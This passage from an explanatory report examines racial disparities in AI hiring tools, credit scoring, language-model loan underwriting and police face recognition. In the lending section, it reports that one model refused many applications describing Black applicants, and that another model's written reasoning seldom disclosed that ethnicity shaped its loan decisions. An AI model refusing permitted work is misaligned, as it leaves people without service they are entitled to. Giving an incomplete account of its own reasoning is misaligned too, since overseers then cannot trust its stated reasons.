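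### The results by position

Bommasani and colleagues tested only positions where at least 30 applicants had reported their race, which left 772 of the 1,746 for the Black comparison. The table gives the results after a correction for multiple tests, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged positions to 5%. The last row shows how many more recommendations each group would have received if every flagged position had recommended its members at the same rate as that position's most selected group.

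| | Black | Asian | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positions tested | 772 | 883 | 748 | 877 |
| Positions with adverse impact | 82 (10.6%) | 47 (5.3%) | 6 (0.8%) | 4 (0.5%) |
| Applications to those positions | 39,986 (25.9%) | 115,317 (14.7%) | 2,081 (1.6%) | 5,232 (0.8%) |
| People who applied to at least one | 36,921 (30.7%) | 105,118 (18.5%) | 2,063 (2.0%) | 5,232 (1.1%) |
| Additional recommendations at equal rates | 11,513 | 29,320 | 647 | 1,519 |

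Without the correction, 136 positions (17.6%) show adverse impact on Black applicants. The researchers prefer the lower, corrected figure but note that the higher one may matter just as much for legal enforcement, because the EEOC can choose to investigate the positions that look worst.

At the flagged positions, the 11,513 missing recommendations across 39,986 applications amount to an average shortfall of about 29 percentage points. This probably overstates the underlying gap somewhat, because positions where chance widened the gap were more likely to be flagged. The shortfall is still much larger than the two-point gaps in the name experiments, though those experiments compared matched applicants.

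The flagged positions more than account for the pooled gap between Black and White applicants. Adding 11,513 recommendations to the Black total would raise the pooled Black rate from 52.5% to about 60%, above the White rate of 58.3%. In the other positions, Black applicants therefore either did comparatively well or applied to jobs with higher pass rates.

Adverse impact on Black applicants was more common in some occupations than others. It appeared in 8 of 48 computing and mathematical positions, 16 of 115 in business and finance, and 5 of 34 in management, but only 2 of 64 in sales. These comparisons are rough, because more than half of the tested positions had no occupation code.

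Black women sent 43.8% of their applications to positions with adverse impact on Black women, and Black men sent 35.4% of theirs to positions with adverse impact on Black men. Both figures are higher than the 25.9% for Black applicants as a whole, but part of the increase may come from the method. Adverse impact is measured against the group with the highest selection rate, and that rate tends to be higher when each race is split by gender, because there are twice as many groups and each is smaller.

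### Applications are not applicants

Several accounts of the study mix up two rows of the table. About 26% of Black applicants' *applications* went to positions with adverse impact on Black applicants, and about 31% of Black *applicants* applied to at least one such position. The second share is larger because one such application is enough for a person to be counted. A Black applicant who applies to three positions, one of them with adverse impact, is counted in the 31%, but only one of the three applications is counted in the 26%.

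Even the researchers' own summary for general readers, Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), gives 26% as the share of Black applicants. Lichtenberg (2026) reported both figures correctly in the text of a *Fortune* article, *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’*, but the headline confused them.

Neither percentage is the share of Black applicants who lost a recommendation because of a disparity. Many Black applicants to the flagged positions were recommended, and many of the others would not have been recommended even at equal rates. The 11,513 additional recommendations equal about 7% of all applications from Black applicants.

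### Why models that passed the test could fail in use

The audit and the later study are consistent because they measured pass rates in different groups of people. Before deployment, the audit tested the system on a balanced sample of past players from many countries and industries. Applicants for one job at one company are not a random draw from that sample. For instance, an employer that finds most of its White applicants at university fairs and most of its Black applicants through a job board may receive two groups who play the games quite differently.

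The search for a fair model may also have inflated its test results. If data scientists try many combinations of features on the same test group and keep the one with the best ratio, that ratio will be partly due to luck and will tend to drop with new people. Timing and customisation may also have contributed, since the records cover four years, whereas the audit covered the standard process in one summer, and some employers asked for changes to that process. Nobody has tested how much each of these explanations contributes.

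According to Wilson and colleagues, pymetrics continuously tested its models on real applicants after deployment. If it had tested each position separately, as its guide required, it would probably have noticed many of the 82 positions. But the guide excludes any group that makes up less than 2% of a position's data, which may have removed Black applicants from some of the checks. The published records do not show what the company found or changed. Harver, which now owns pymetrics, did not respond when Lichtenberg asked for comment.

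### What the records leave open

Race is missing for 60% of applicants, partly because employers could decide whether pymetrics asked for it. Bommasani and colleagues expect their counts to be too low, because they could not test positions with few responses or count affected applicants who gave no answer. That is plausible, but it is harder to guess whether the ratios are too high or too low, since people who report their race may differ from those who don't.

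The researchers also applied a US legal standard to a worldwide applicant pool. Only 16% of applicants listed the United States as their country and 7% listed India, while more than half listed no country. The most common city was London. This mix of countries affects the Asian results most, because "Asian" may describe different people in an American applicant pool than in an Indian one. It also means that not all 82 positions are potential cases under Title VII.

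The records do not measure job performance, so they cannot show whether an employer could justify a model with a low ratio, or whether another model would have worked as well with a smaller disparity. It is also unclear who is responsible when an employer picks the examples and a vendor builds the model. Applicants have raised this question in a lawsuit against another vendor, Workday.

The records also lack the final hiring decisions. With 2,404 applications per position, recruiters are unlikely to have hired many people whom the model rejected, but they may have widened or narrowed the racial gap among those it recommended. The findings come from a single vendor, which used games to assess applicants, so they may not apply to systems that screen résumés, let alone to the language models that employers have adopted since.

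The largest gap in the evidence is the lack of a comparison with human hiring decisions. The Stanford HAI summary describes the study as showing that these tools "increase racial bias", but the study has no data on how the same employers chose applicants before they used pymetrics, or would have chosen without it. Bommasani and his co-authors mention in a footnote that the large name experiment by Kline and colleagues found discrimination against Black names in 7% of jobs. The 7% figure measures disparate treatment, so it is not comparable with the 10.6% here.

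### Rejection by every employer

Bommasani and colleagues also asked whether one vendor's models repeatedly reject the same people. Among people who applied to four positions, 10% received no recommendation. If each position had independently rejected 41.8% of its applicants, the average rate, the figure would be about 3%. The researchers' more careful baseline, which uses each position's actual rejection rate, is also well below the observed rates. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4% received no recommendation, though there were only 522 such people.

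Some overlap is unavoidable when different models score the same game results. In a simulation, the researchers ran a sample of applicants through 495 models, and even the least successful applicant was recommended by 52 of them. Repeated rejection therefore depended partly on where people applied.

The calculation covers applicants of every race together, so this is not a racial finding. It is also unclear how much shared algorithms are to blame. The researchers contrast the result with the Kline experiment, in which rejections by different employers were close to independent. But Kline and his co-authors designed their fictional applicants to be about equally appealing, which gave employers little reason to reject the same ones. Real applicants differ, and separate employers looking for the same skills would reject some of the same people even without a shared algorithm.

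### An algorithm that interviewed more Black and Hispanic applicants

The pymetrics models picked out people who resembled current employees. They used *supervised learning*, in which a model learns from past cases with known outcomes. This method favours the kinds of people an employer already knows. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) compared supervised learning with an algorithm that also gives weight to gaining information about less familiar candidates.

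The records cover 88,666 applications for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science at a Fortune 500 company from January 2016 to April 2019. Recruiters rejected about 95% of applicants based on their résumés alone. Black and Hispanic people made up 13% of applicants but under 5% of those hired.

The researchers trained a standard model on applicants interviewed in 2016 and 2017 to predict who would be hired if interviewed. They then let it choose among the applicants of 2018 and early 2019, in rounds of 100, adding new outcomes to its data after each round. The second algorithm started from the same predictions but added a bonus for uncertainty:

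score = predicted chance of being hired + 1.96 × uncertainty

The uncertainty is larger for applicants whose education, work history or other characteristics are unusual in the training data. In an invented example, one applicant has a predicted chance of 12% with an uncertainty of 2 points, and another has 10% with an uncertainty of 5 points. The standard model ranks the first higher. The exploring algorithm adds a bonus of about twice the uncertainty, which gives scores of about 15.9 and 19.8, so it selects the second for an interview. It then raises its estimate for similar people if that applicant does well and lowers it if not. Either way, the bonus shrinks as the data accumulate.

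| Who chooses the interviewees | Black or Hispanic share of interviewees | Estimated share of interviewees hired |
|---|---|---|
| Company recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Standard algorithm | 4.2% | 32% |
| Exploring algorithm | 24.3% | 27% |

Both algorithms selected interviewees who were much more likely to be hired than the recruiters' choices, and both selected more women. The standard algorithm cut the Black and Hispanic share by more than half, while the exploring one more than doubled it, with a hiring rate five percentage points lower than the standard algorithm's.

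The hiring rates are estimates because nobody knows how applicants would have done in interviews they never had. Li and colleagues estimated those outcomes from the results of interviewed applicants with similar records. This works only if recruiters did not act on useful information missing from the data. That assumption is fairly safe here because the recruiters never met the applicants and saw little beyond the standardised fields in the data.

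A second check avoids that assumption. The company assigned applicants to recruiters at random, and some recruiters were much more lenient than others. Among applicants who got an interview only because they drew a lenient recruiter, those with high scores from the exploring algorithm were more likely to be hired and more likely to be Black or Hispanic. This is the stronger evidence that the company was overlooking good candidates, but it applies only to borderline applicants.

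The exploring algorithm might also have legal problems. If Black and Hispanic applicants are one group and everyone else is another, the shares above imply an impact ratio of about 0.69 under the recruiters and 0.29 under the standard algorithm, both against Black and Hispanic applicants. Under the exploring algorithm, the ratio is about 0.47 against everyone else. The main version also used race and ethnicity as inputs. A version without race, ethnicity or gender still chose more Black and Hispanic applicants than the recruiters had, and it chose more Asian and fewer White applicants than the main version.

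The company never deployed either algorithm. In the simulation, the algorithms could learn only from people whom recruiters had interviewed, so a live version might behave differently. "Quality" here means getting hired by this company, whose managers may have been biased. Li and her co-authors also point out that once the bonuses shrink, the higher Black and Hispanic share will last only if those candidates succeed at similar rates.

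Field studies of recruiters working with algorithms have also produced mixed results. Bommasani and colleagues cite research by Cowgill and by Hoffman, Kahn and Li in which following an algorithm's recommendations led employers to better or less traditional candidates. They also cite a 2024 study of a large company by Bursell and Roumbanis, in which people who had algorithmic recommendations made more discriminatory choices than people deciding alone. The effect of a hiring algorithm thus depends partly on how recruiters use its recommendations, which the pymetrics records do not cover.

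## Credit scoring and lending

Automation has narrowed racial gaps in loan approvals more clearly than gaps in what borrowers pay. Credit scores also predict default less accurately for minority applicants than for others, and automation has done less to fix this. A lender can reduce any one of these disparities without reducing the other two.

In 2023, US lenders denied 16.6% of Black applicants for conventional home purchase loans, 12.0% of Hispanic White applicants, 9.0% of Asian applicants and 5.8% of non-Hispanic White applicants. *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) quotes these rates from the records that lenders file under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act. The rates are not adjusted for applicants' finances. If everyone not denied counts as approved, the impact ratio for Black applicants relative to non-Hispanic White applicants is 0.89. That satisfies the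 four-fifths rule, although lenders denied Black applicants nearly three times as often.

### Automation and loan approvals

The clearest case of automation narrowing a gap comes from the Paycheck Protection Program (PPP), which the US government set up to help small businesses keep their employees during the pandemic. Private lenders handled the $806 billion in loans and chose which firms to serve, but a federal guarantee removed the credit risk, so they had little financial reason to avoid firms they considered risky.

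*Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access* (Howell, Kuchler and colleagues, 2024) found that Black-owned firms got their PPP loans mainly from fintech lenders, which process applications automatically. An earlier version of the study, *Racial Disparities in Access to Small Business Credit*, found that Black-owned firms were 12.1 percentage points more likely than other firms to borrow from a fintech lender, after controlling for postcode, industry, loan size and approval date. When traditional banks automated their own loan processing, their PPP lending to Black-owned firms rose.

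Howell and her co-authors give three reasons: automation made smaller loans practical, extended banks' geographic reach and removed human bias from decisions. Two patterns support the third. Black-owned firms relied on fintech lenders most in areas with high racial animus. They were also least likely to get loans from small and mid-sized banks, where staff had the most room for subjective judgement, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research summary *Racial Disparities in Paycheck Protection Program Lending* (2021). Differences in applications, existing bank relationships, firm performance and fraud could not fully explain the results.

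The rise in lending to Black-owned firms after banks automated is stronger evidence than the comparison between banks and fintech lenders, because firms choose where to apply. It shows what can happen when software replaces a loan officer's discretion. But lenders in the Paycheck Protection Program (PPP) automated paperwork and did not need to predict who would repay, so the result does not show that a credit-scoring model would treat the same firms fairly.

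Two studies of mortgage lending found smaller racial disparities in approvals at fintech lenders or where lenders used automated underwriting, software that recommends whether to approve a loan. In a 2019 working paper, Bartlett, Morse and colleagues estimated that discrimination led lenders to reject between 740,000 and 1.3 million minority applications from 2009 to 2015, but they found no discrimination in approvals by fintech lenders. Hurtado and Sakong (2024), in *Racial Disparities in the U.S. Mortgage Market*, found that minority applicants had less access to loans than otherwise identical White applicants, even at the same bank and with the same loan officer. This gap was smaller where lenders used automated underwriting, though the gap in loan prices was slightly larger. Differences between the loans that lenders send through the software and those they don't may account for some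 of this association.

### What borrowers with the same credit risk pay

Lenders charge riskier borrowers more, so a racial gap in interest rates could reflect risk. *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era* (Bartlett, Morse and colleagues, 2022) holds risk constant by studying loans guaranteed by Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies that back many US mortgages. *Minority Borrowers Pay More, Even under Algorithmic Lending*, from the National Bureau of Economic Research, explains that each company protects the lender against default in return for a fee, which depends on the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the home's value. The lender therefore has no credit-risk reason to charge different rates to borrowers with the same score and loan-to-value ratio.

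Black and Latino borrowers paid significantly more interest, at a total extra cost of over $450 million a year. The 2019 version of the study put the gap on home purchase loans at 7.9 basis points (a basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point). On a $300,000 loan, that is about $237 in the first year.

Fintech lenders had similar price gaps on mortgages backed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. On mortgages insured by the Federal Housing Administration, their gaps were smaller for loans issued from 2009 to 2015 and for refinancing in 2018 and 2019. Removing face-to-face contact therefore reduced the price gap only in some parts of the market. The remaining gaps may arise because pricing software can set higher prices where borrowers are less likely to compare offers, even without using race.

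Researchers disagree about the size of the racial gap in mortgage prices. Borrowers can pay an upfront fee, known as discount points, to lower their interest rate. If White borrowers do this more often, comparing rates alone will exaggerate the difference in what each group pays overall. Hurtado and Sakong found price gaps of nearly zero in their data.

### Who gains from a more accurate model

A lender that adopts a more accurate model can approve more people from a group while charging many of the group's existing borrowers more. In this invented example, a lender approves applicants whose predicted risk of default is below 10% and charges higher rates as the risk rises. The table shows 100 Black applicants before and after the lender adopts a more detailed model.

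| Applicants | Old predicted risk | New predicted risk | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6% | 3% | Still approved, lower rate |
| 30 | 6% | 8% | Still approved, higher rate |
| 15 | 12% | 5% | Newly approved |
| 35 | 12% | 15% | Still rejected |

Under the new model, approvals rise from 50 to 65, but 30 of the 50 people who would have been approved under the old one now pay more for their loans. The average predicted risk is unchanged, and the new model only gives different risk estimates to people who had the same estimate under the old one.

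*Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2022) compared traditional and machine learning models for predicting default on US mortgages. The machine learning models were more accurate and would probably increase approvals in every group, but they could raise average interest rates for Black and Hispanic borrowers. These borrowers were less likely than others to gain from the new models, and differences in rates increased both between and within groups.

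Fuster and his co-authors consider two possible causes. A flexible model may capture real relationships that a simpler one misses, or it may reconstruct race from other variables, which would be a case of the proxy problem described earlier. They based the predictions on historical loans and used a simple model of the credit market to estimate the effects on approvals and prices. They did not observe what happened at lenders that switched models.

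### Why thin credit files make scores less accurate

Blattner and Nelson (2021) argue in *How Costly is Noise?* that thin files, which are credit records with few accounts or a short history, make credit scores noisier for minority applicants. A noisy score can be right on average but far too high or too low for many individuals.

Blattner and Nelson used credit records for 50 million people from 2009 to 2017 and inferred minority status from names and addresses. Lenders never learn whether a rejected mortgage applicant would have repaid, so the researchers looked at whether applicants fell at least 90 days behind on other debts, such as credit cards and car loans, within two years.

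One measure of a credit score's accuracy is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen person who repaid had a better score than a randomly chosen person who defaulted. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC of VantageScore 3.0, a widely used score, was 7% lower for minority applicants than for others.

A lender can allow for noise by discounting the score. In Blattner and Nelson's model, the lender's best estimate keeps only part of the distance between an applicant's score and the average:

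estimate = average + share kept × (score − average)

share kept = variance of true creditworthiness ÷ (variance of true creditworthiness + variance of noise)

Suppose two applicants each appear to be 20 points above average. The first has a detailed credit file, so the lender keeps 80% of the difference and estimates +16. The second has a thin file, so the lender keeps 50% and estimates +10. With a cut-off of +12, the lender approves the first and rejects the second. If the second applicant is just as creditworthy as the first, the lender has turned away a good borrower for lack of information.

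Noise can also help an applicant. If both applicants appear to be 20 points *below* average, the estimates are −10 for the person with the thin file and −16 for the other, so a cut-off of −12 would approve only the person with the thin file. Noise reduces a group's approvals when the cut-off is above that group's average. This seems to have been true of minority applicants in this study, since lenders approved only about 35% of them, compared with more than half of other applicants.

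The 80% and 50% in the example imply that the standard deviation of the noise is twice as large for the thin file. Blattner and Nelson estimate a similar ratio, with a standard deviation 2.2 times as large for minority applicants as for other applicants. When they simulated giving both groups equally precise scores, the minority approval rate rose by 8 percentage points, closing about half of the gap. Nearly half of that increase came from approving previously rejected applicants who were good risks by the lenders' own standard.

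Better software would not solve the problem. Blattner and Nelson built their own models from the records of 364,979 mortgage applicants, using up to 219 variables. Training a separate model for minority applicants or giving them equal weight in training barely changed the accuracy gap. In the earlier invented hiring example, the smaller group suffered because the model fitted the larger one. Here, the same variables predict default in much the same way for both groups, but minority applicants' records contain less information.

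The score had an AUC of 0.72 for people with one or two accounts, compared with 0.85 for those with 10 to 14. Minority consumers were about twice as likely to have only one or two accounts. Differences in the number of accounts, the mix of loans and past defaults explained 46% of the accuracy gap. Most of the rest came from people with no past default. Adding records from payday lenders did not reduce it. Blattner and Nelson suggest that less stable incomes may make a first default harder to predict.

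The study has important limits. It combines all minority groups, and its simulation of equally precise scores assumes lenders know how noisy each group's scores are and adjust for it. A lender that applied one cut-off to raw scores would treat the two applicants in the example alike, but would still make more mistakes about people with thin credit files.

### Whether credit history is a fair control

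Researchers usually test for discrimination by comparing applicants with similar finances. Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2025), in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, did so with confidential application data. Minority applicants tended to have lower credit scores and larger debts relative to their assets, and automated underwriting systems that never receive race approved them less often. These and other observable risk factors explained most of the racial gap in denials, leaving a gap of 1 to 2 percentage points. Risk factors that the researchers could not observe directly explained at least part of that gap. In the working-paper version, they conclude that differential treatment has recently played a smaller role than earlier research suggested.

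Controlling for applicants' finances gives fairly good evidence about disparate treatment by lenders, but it doesn't explain why those finances differ. If past discrimination lowered Black applicants' credit scores by 20 points, and lenders now treat everyone with the same score alike, a comparison at equal scores would find no gap, even though the earlier discrimination had kept some Black applicants below the cut-off. A researcher who wanted to measure the effect of that discrimination would miss it by controlling for credit score. Controlling for a recommendation from underwriting software creates the same problem, because any disparity in the software's recommendations is then left out of the measured gap.

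Blattner and Nelson describe how such an effect could persist. People who cannot get credit end up with thinner credit files, which makes it harder for them to get credit later. Blattner and Nelson argue that when credit records explain much of a gap, it becomes more important to understand the history behind those records.

The case for the controls is that lenders need to know who will repay, and a credit record can predict default whatever caused the record. Leaving out relevant risks would mean attributing to lenders a difference they did not create. Blattner and Nelson's results give this argument some support. If lenders held minority applicants to a higher standard, minority borrowers who only just got a loan should default less often than comparable White borrowers. The estimated default rates at the margin were roughly equal, at 6.9% for minority borrowers and 6.3% for others.

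Both arguments can be right, since lenders may treat applicants with equal records equally even when those records reflect earlier disadvantage. Automation can help where staff treat similar applicants differently, as the PPP results suggest, but it can't supply information missing from a credit file, so that problem needs a different remedy.

### Language models asked to underwrite mortgages

Language models have no built-in financial target, and they may bring associations from their training text into a loan decision. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2025) made six versions of each of 1,000 real mortgage applications from 2022, describing the applicant as Black or White with a credit score of 640, 715 or 790. They asked GPT-4 Turbo whether to approve each loan and at what interest rate. In further experiments, they replaced the stated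 race with a name or a city, or told the model to "use no bias".

| Signal of race | Approval, Black minus White (percentage points) | Interest rate, Black minus White (basis points) |
|---|---|---|
| Race stated | −8.5 | +35 |
| Name only | −1.3 | +10 |
| City only | −0.3 (not significant) | +6 |
| Race stated, with "use no bias" | about 0 | +14 |

Stating that an applicant was Black lowered the chance of approval about as much as taking 120 points off a White applicant's credit score. The gaps were larger for applicants with low scores. Names and cities had much smaller effects, but these are more relevant to practice because a lender would not normally tell its software an applicant's race. The effect of city is harder to attribute to race, since cities with more Black residents differ in other ways that could affect a loan.

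The instruction to use no bias removed the approval gap and about 60% of the rate gap. An instruction to comply with fair-lending law removed about 70% of the approval gap and 30% of the rate gap.

Bowen and colleagues repeated the main test on seven other models available in April 2024. All eight models suggested higher interest rates for Black applicants, but the approval results varied. The smaller Llama 3 model approved everyone. Claude 3 Opus gave a usable answer for only 74% of the applications that described the applicant as Black, but for nearly all of those that described the applicant as White. The unusable answers were often refusals stating that race should not affect lending. In a customer service tool, such refusals could themselves leave Black customers worse off.

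A separate test used 1,000 real loans with the borrowers' actual credit scores. When the prompt omitted race, GPT-4 Turbo suggested rates that averaged 30 basis points higher for Black borrowers. Controls for credit score, debt and loan-to-value ratio reduced the gap to 5.5 basis points, which was not statistically significant. When the prompt stated race, the gap was 43 basis points after the same controls.

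The researchers argue that such a gap would not maximise profit, because Black borrowers were not significantly more likely to fall behind on payments. This is weak support for the argument because the estimate is imprecise. Their 2026 slides give the difference in delinquency as 1.1 percentage points with a standard error of 4.2, so the rate among Black borrowers could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 points lower to about 9 points higher.

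### Later tests and the limits of anti-bias instructions

Tests published since then disagree on the direction of the gap. Cook and Kazinnik (2025), in *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, gave five open-weight models 197 simulated applicants with full financial profiles. Every model charged Black applicants more on average, by 5 to 32 basis points. But when the prompt contained only race and a credit score, one of the models, Command R, charged Black applicants 97 basis points less. The same model can appear to favour or penalise Black borrowers depending on how much other information the prompt contains.

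Two studies found no penalty for minority applicants. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026), a model approved 27.27% of 1,500 applications with White names and 27.13% of the same applications with Black names. Changing the name altered 22 decisions, 12 in favour of the White name and 10 in favour of the Black one. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4 favoured minority applicants for loans by about 6 percentage points when the application stated their ethnicity. The model's written reasoning mentioned this influence in only 1.7% of cases. The audit of newer commercial models by Vohra and Ravikiran, described earlier, found no significant racial gap in lending.

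Agarwal and colleagues found large gaps when they changed the neighbourhood on loan applications and left race unstated. They created 8,373 pairs from real applications that lenders in five states had denied. One version in each pair kept the original neighbourhood, where many residents were Black, Hispanic or Asian. The other used a mostly White neighbourhood in the same metropolitan area with a similar relative income. The applicant's finances were identical in both versions.

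Under the basic prompt, Llama 3.1 8B denied the minority-neighbourhood version 12.0 percentage points more often on average, and 20.6 points more often for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York. The average gap was 8.8 points for a finance-trained Llama model, 4.1 for Qwen 2.5 and 0.6 for Mistral.

Mistral's reasons for denial varied by neighbourhood, although its decisions barely changed. Among New York applications that it denied in both versions, its reasons included "Other" 51.3% of the time for Hispanic neighbourhoods and 7.7% for White ones. An applicant can't correct or dispute a reason like that. The finance-trained Llama cited credit history more often for minority neighbourhoods in several comparisons, although the prompt contained no credit history.

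Instructions against bias had no consistent effect. Telling Llama 3.1 to ignore neighbourhood demographics cut its gap from 12.0 points to 5.6, but telling it to act as a fair-lending examiner raised the gap to 14.1. For Qwen, a general instruction to be fair and obey the law raised the gap from 4.1 to 6.8. Some of these instructions also increased the use of "Other" for minority neighbourhoods. That "use no bias" worked with GPT-4 Turbo is therefore weak evidence that such an instruction will work with another model.

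The neighbourhood gaps may be smaller in practice. The models were small, and the prompts left out credit scores, which may have made the models rely more on the neighbourhood. The prompts also stated the percentage of minority residents, a much plainer signal than an address. Agarwal and her co-authors add that they did not use each model's normal prompt format, which could have weakened the anti-bias instructions in particular.

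Cook and Kazinnik worry that an instruction may mask a bias without removing it. They instead adjusted the models' internal activations, much as Karvonen and Marks did for hiring. This reduced the racial gap by a third on average and by up to 70%.

### How lenders use AI

Bowen and colleagues, like Cook and Kazinnik, say that lenders do not normally let an off-the-shelf language model decide mortgage applications, so these experiments do not describe current underwriting.

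A 2023 report by FHLBank San Francisco found that Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac, large lenders and fintech firms were the main users of AI in marketing, underwriting, property valuation and fraud detection. According to industry figures cited by Agarwal and her co-authors, 38% of mortgage lenders used AI in 2024, and 63% of those relied on outside products for tasks such as sorting documents, underwriting and scoring risk. The figures do not separate language models from older software. Freddie Mac (December 2025) and Fannie Mae (April 2026) have issued rules that require lenders to document and oversee their AI systems. Federal fair-lending rules are also changing.

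Racial disparities are harder to measure outside mortgage lending because US law bars lenders from collecting applicants' race for most other loans. The audit of a fintech lender in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025) therefore had to infer race, and it could test only prices, not approvals. Outsiders rarely examine a named lender's model, though they have done so at the online lenders Upstart and Earnest.

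Mortgage lenders have also begun to use AI agents to prepare applications, according to DAPLab at Columbia University, which published a set of tests for these agents in June 2026. The tasks include matching pay deposits to an employer and flagging large deposits for scrutiny. In *MortarBench* (2026), seven general-purpose models classified money transfers as foreign in 15.7% of cases when the attached name was English and in 74.0% when it was not. A purpose-built agent reduced the difference from 58.3 percentage points to 33.1. An applicant whose relatives have non-English names could therefore face extra questions about a family gift towards a down payment, and an audit of approvals and interest rates would not detect this.

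## Face recognition errors and police use

Face recognition software often makes more false matches for some racial groups than for others, but the size of the gap depends on the algorithm and the settings its operator chooses. In British government tests published in 2025, the algorithm that police were using had large racial gaps at some settings, while its planned replacement made no errors at its best settings. A false match harms someone only if people act on it, and police in the United States are known to have arrested at least 15 people after acting on false matches.

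### Verification, identification and the match threshold

*Verification* compares two faces, as when someone unlocks a phone with their face. *Identification* compares one face with many, as when police search custody photographs for a man filmed by a shop's camera. In both cases the software gives each pair of faces a similarity score and reports a match when the score is above a *threshold* that the operator chooses.

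A *false match* pairs images of two different people, and a *missed match* is a failure to pair two images of the same person. Raising the similarity score required for a match reduces false matches but increases missed ones, because some images of the same person, such as an old photograph and a blurred new one, also have low scores.

Identification gives the software more chances to go wrong. If two strangers match with probability *f*, a search of *N* photographs produces at least one false match with a probability of roughly

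1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*

If the false match rate *f* is one in a million per comparison, a single verification check will almost never produce a false match, but a search of 180,000 photographs will produce at least one about 16% of the time. A search of 19 million will produce about 19 on average.

A vendor can truthfully describe a face recognition system as at least 99% accurate for every group even if it produces false matches ten times as often for one group as for another. Suppose police run 10,000 searches in each of two groups for people who are not in the database. If 0.1% of searches produce a false match in the first group and 1% do in the second, police get 10 false matches in the first group and 100 in the second.

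### Gender Shades and NIST's 2019 report

The best-known study of race and face software is *Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. It tested products from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ on photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The highest error rate among the three products was 34.7% for darker-skinned women and 0.8% for lighter-skinned men.

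Those products guessed whether a face belonged to a man or a woman. Gender classification does not compare one face with another, so the 34.7% figure does not estimate how often police software confuses two people. Vendors revised their products in response to the study. According to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*, the study also prompted the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to start measuring demographic differences in face recognition.

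In December 2019 NIST reported on 189 face recognition algorithms, most of them commercial. False match rates in verification often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while rates of missed matches usually differed by less than a factor of 3. Many algorithms had high false match rates for African and East Asian faces, but several developed in China had low rates for East Asian faces, which suggests that the choice of training photographs explains part of the gap.

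NIST said that demographic differences in error rates depended on the algorithm, the application and the data. Its summary, reproduced by Explore AI Ethics (2019), noted that some developers had supplied highly accurate identification algorithms with no detectable gap in false matches. The Security Industry Association, which represents the industry, agrees with NIST on this point and counts six such suppliers in *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics*. News reports sometimes attribute the larger differences to every algorithm. South West Londoner, for example, wrote that the 189 algorithms were 10 to 100 times more likely to misidentify Black and Asian faces.

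### NIST's current results

NIST still tests new algorithms as developers submit them. The top-ranked ones now have very small differences between groups, according to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man*. In a presentation covering algorithms up to 2026, NIST's Grother described broad, lasting gains in accuracy and listed the continued use of old algorithms as a risk.

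However, an algorithm can have a low average error rate and still have a racial gap. To measure missed matches, NIST's *FRTE Demographics* sets each algorithm's threshold so that one comparison in 100,000 produces a false match overall, then compares airport immigration photographs with better-quality portraits. If half of all comparisons involved a group with 0.2 false matches per 100,000 and the other half involved a group with 1.8, the algorithm would meet the overall target despite a ninefold gap.

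The results also come from verification tests. NIST warns that the same demographic effects matter for search tools that run a verification algorithm on each photograph in turn and sort the scores. Other search tools need their own tests. The tests that British police commissioned are more informative about identification, because the same laboratory ran an old and a new algorithm on the same photographs.

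### The UK Police National Database

Police forces across the UK can search about 19 million custody images in the Police National Database, and run about 25,000 searches a month. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025), published on 4 December, disclosed that the search algorithm was more likely to wrongly include people from some demographic groups in its results "in a limited set of circumstances". Police were using version 5.5 of the algorithm, made by Cognitec, and Biometric Update reported that the current version was 5.9.

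*Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports a test by the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national centre for measurement. The laboratory photographed 401 people from acting agencies and the police cadets. It mixed their reference portraits with about 180,000 custody images, split evenly between Asian, Black and White people and between men and women. It then ran 3,513 searches for people who were in the database and 3,914 for people who were not.

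In the table, "found" is the share of searches for people in the database that returned the right person. "False" is the share of searches for people not in the database that returned somebody anyway.

| Threshold | Found, White | Found, Black | False, White | False, Asian | False, Black | False, Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.3% | 86.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 96.9% | 96.8% | 0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
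| 0.80 | 98.7% | 99.2% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.1% | 99.5% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.7% | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

Raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 eliminated false matches, which had occurred in 2.7% of searches overall, but increased missed matches from 1.0% to 8.1%. The racial gap shifted from false matches to missed matches. At 0.90 the software missed 13.1% of Black people and 8.7% of White people, a statistically significant difference. The two errors can harm different people, since a missed match may leave a crime unsolved and a false match may put an innocent person under suspicion.

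The size of the racial gap in false matches depends on how it is expressed. At a threshold of 0.80, the Black rate is more than 100 times the White rate. At 0.70, the software wrongly matches far more people of both groups, but the Black rate is only about four times the White rate. The Black rate is clearly higher, but the larger ratio is imprecise because the White rate of 0.04% has a standard error of 0.04 percentage points, as one would expect if all the White false matches came from a single volunteer.

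The averages also combine different rates for women and men. At a threshold of 0.80, 9.9% of searches for Black women returned a false match, compared with 0.4% for Black men. Among Asian people, the rate was somewhat higher for men, but the difference was not significant.

The test used clear photographs, and the real database is about 100 times larger than the one in the test. This suggests the police system makes more errors in practice than the table shows at a given threshold, though operators can adjust the threshold to compensate.

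### Why police lowered the threshold again

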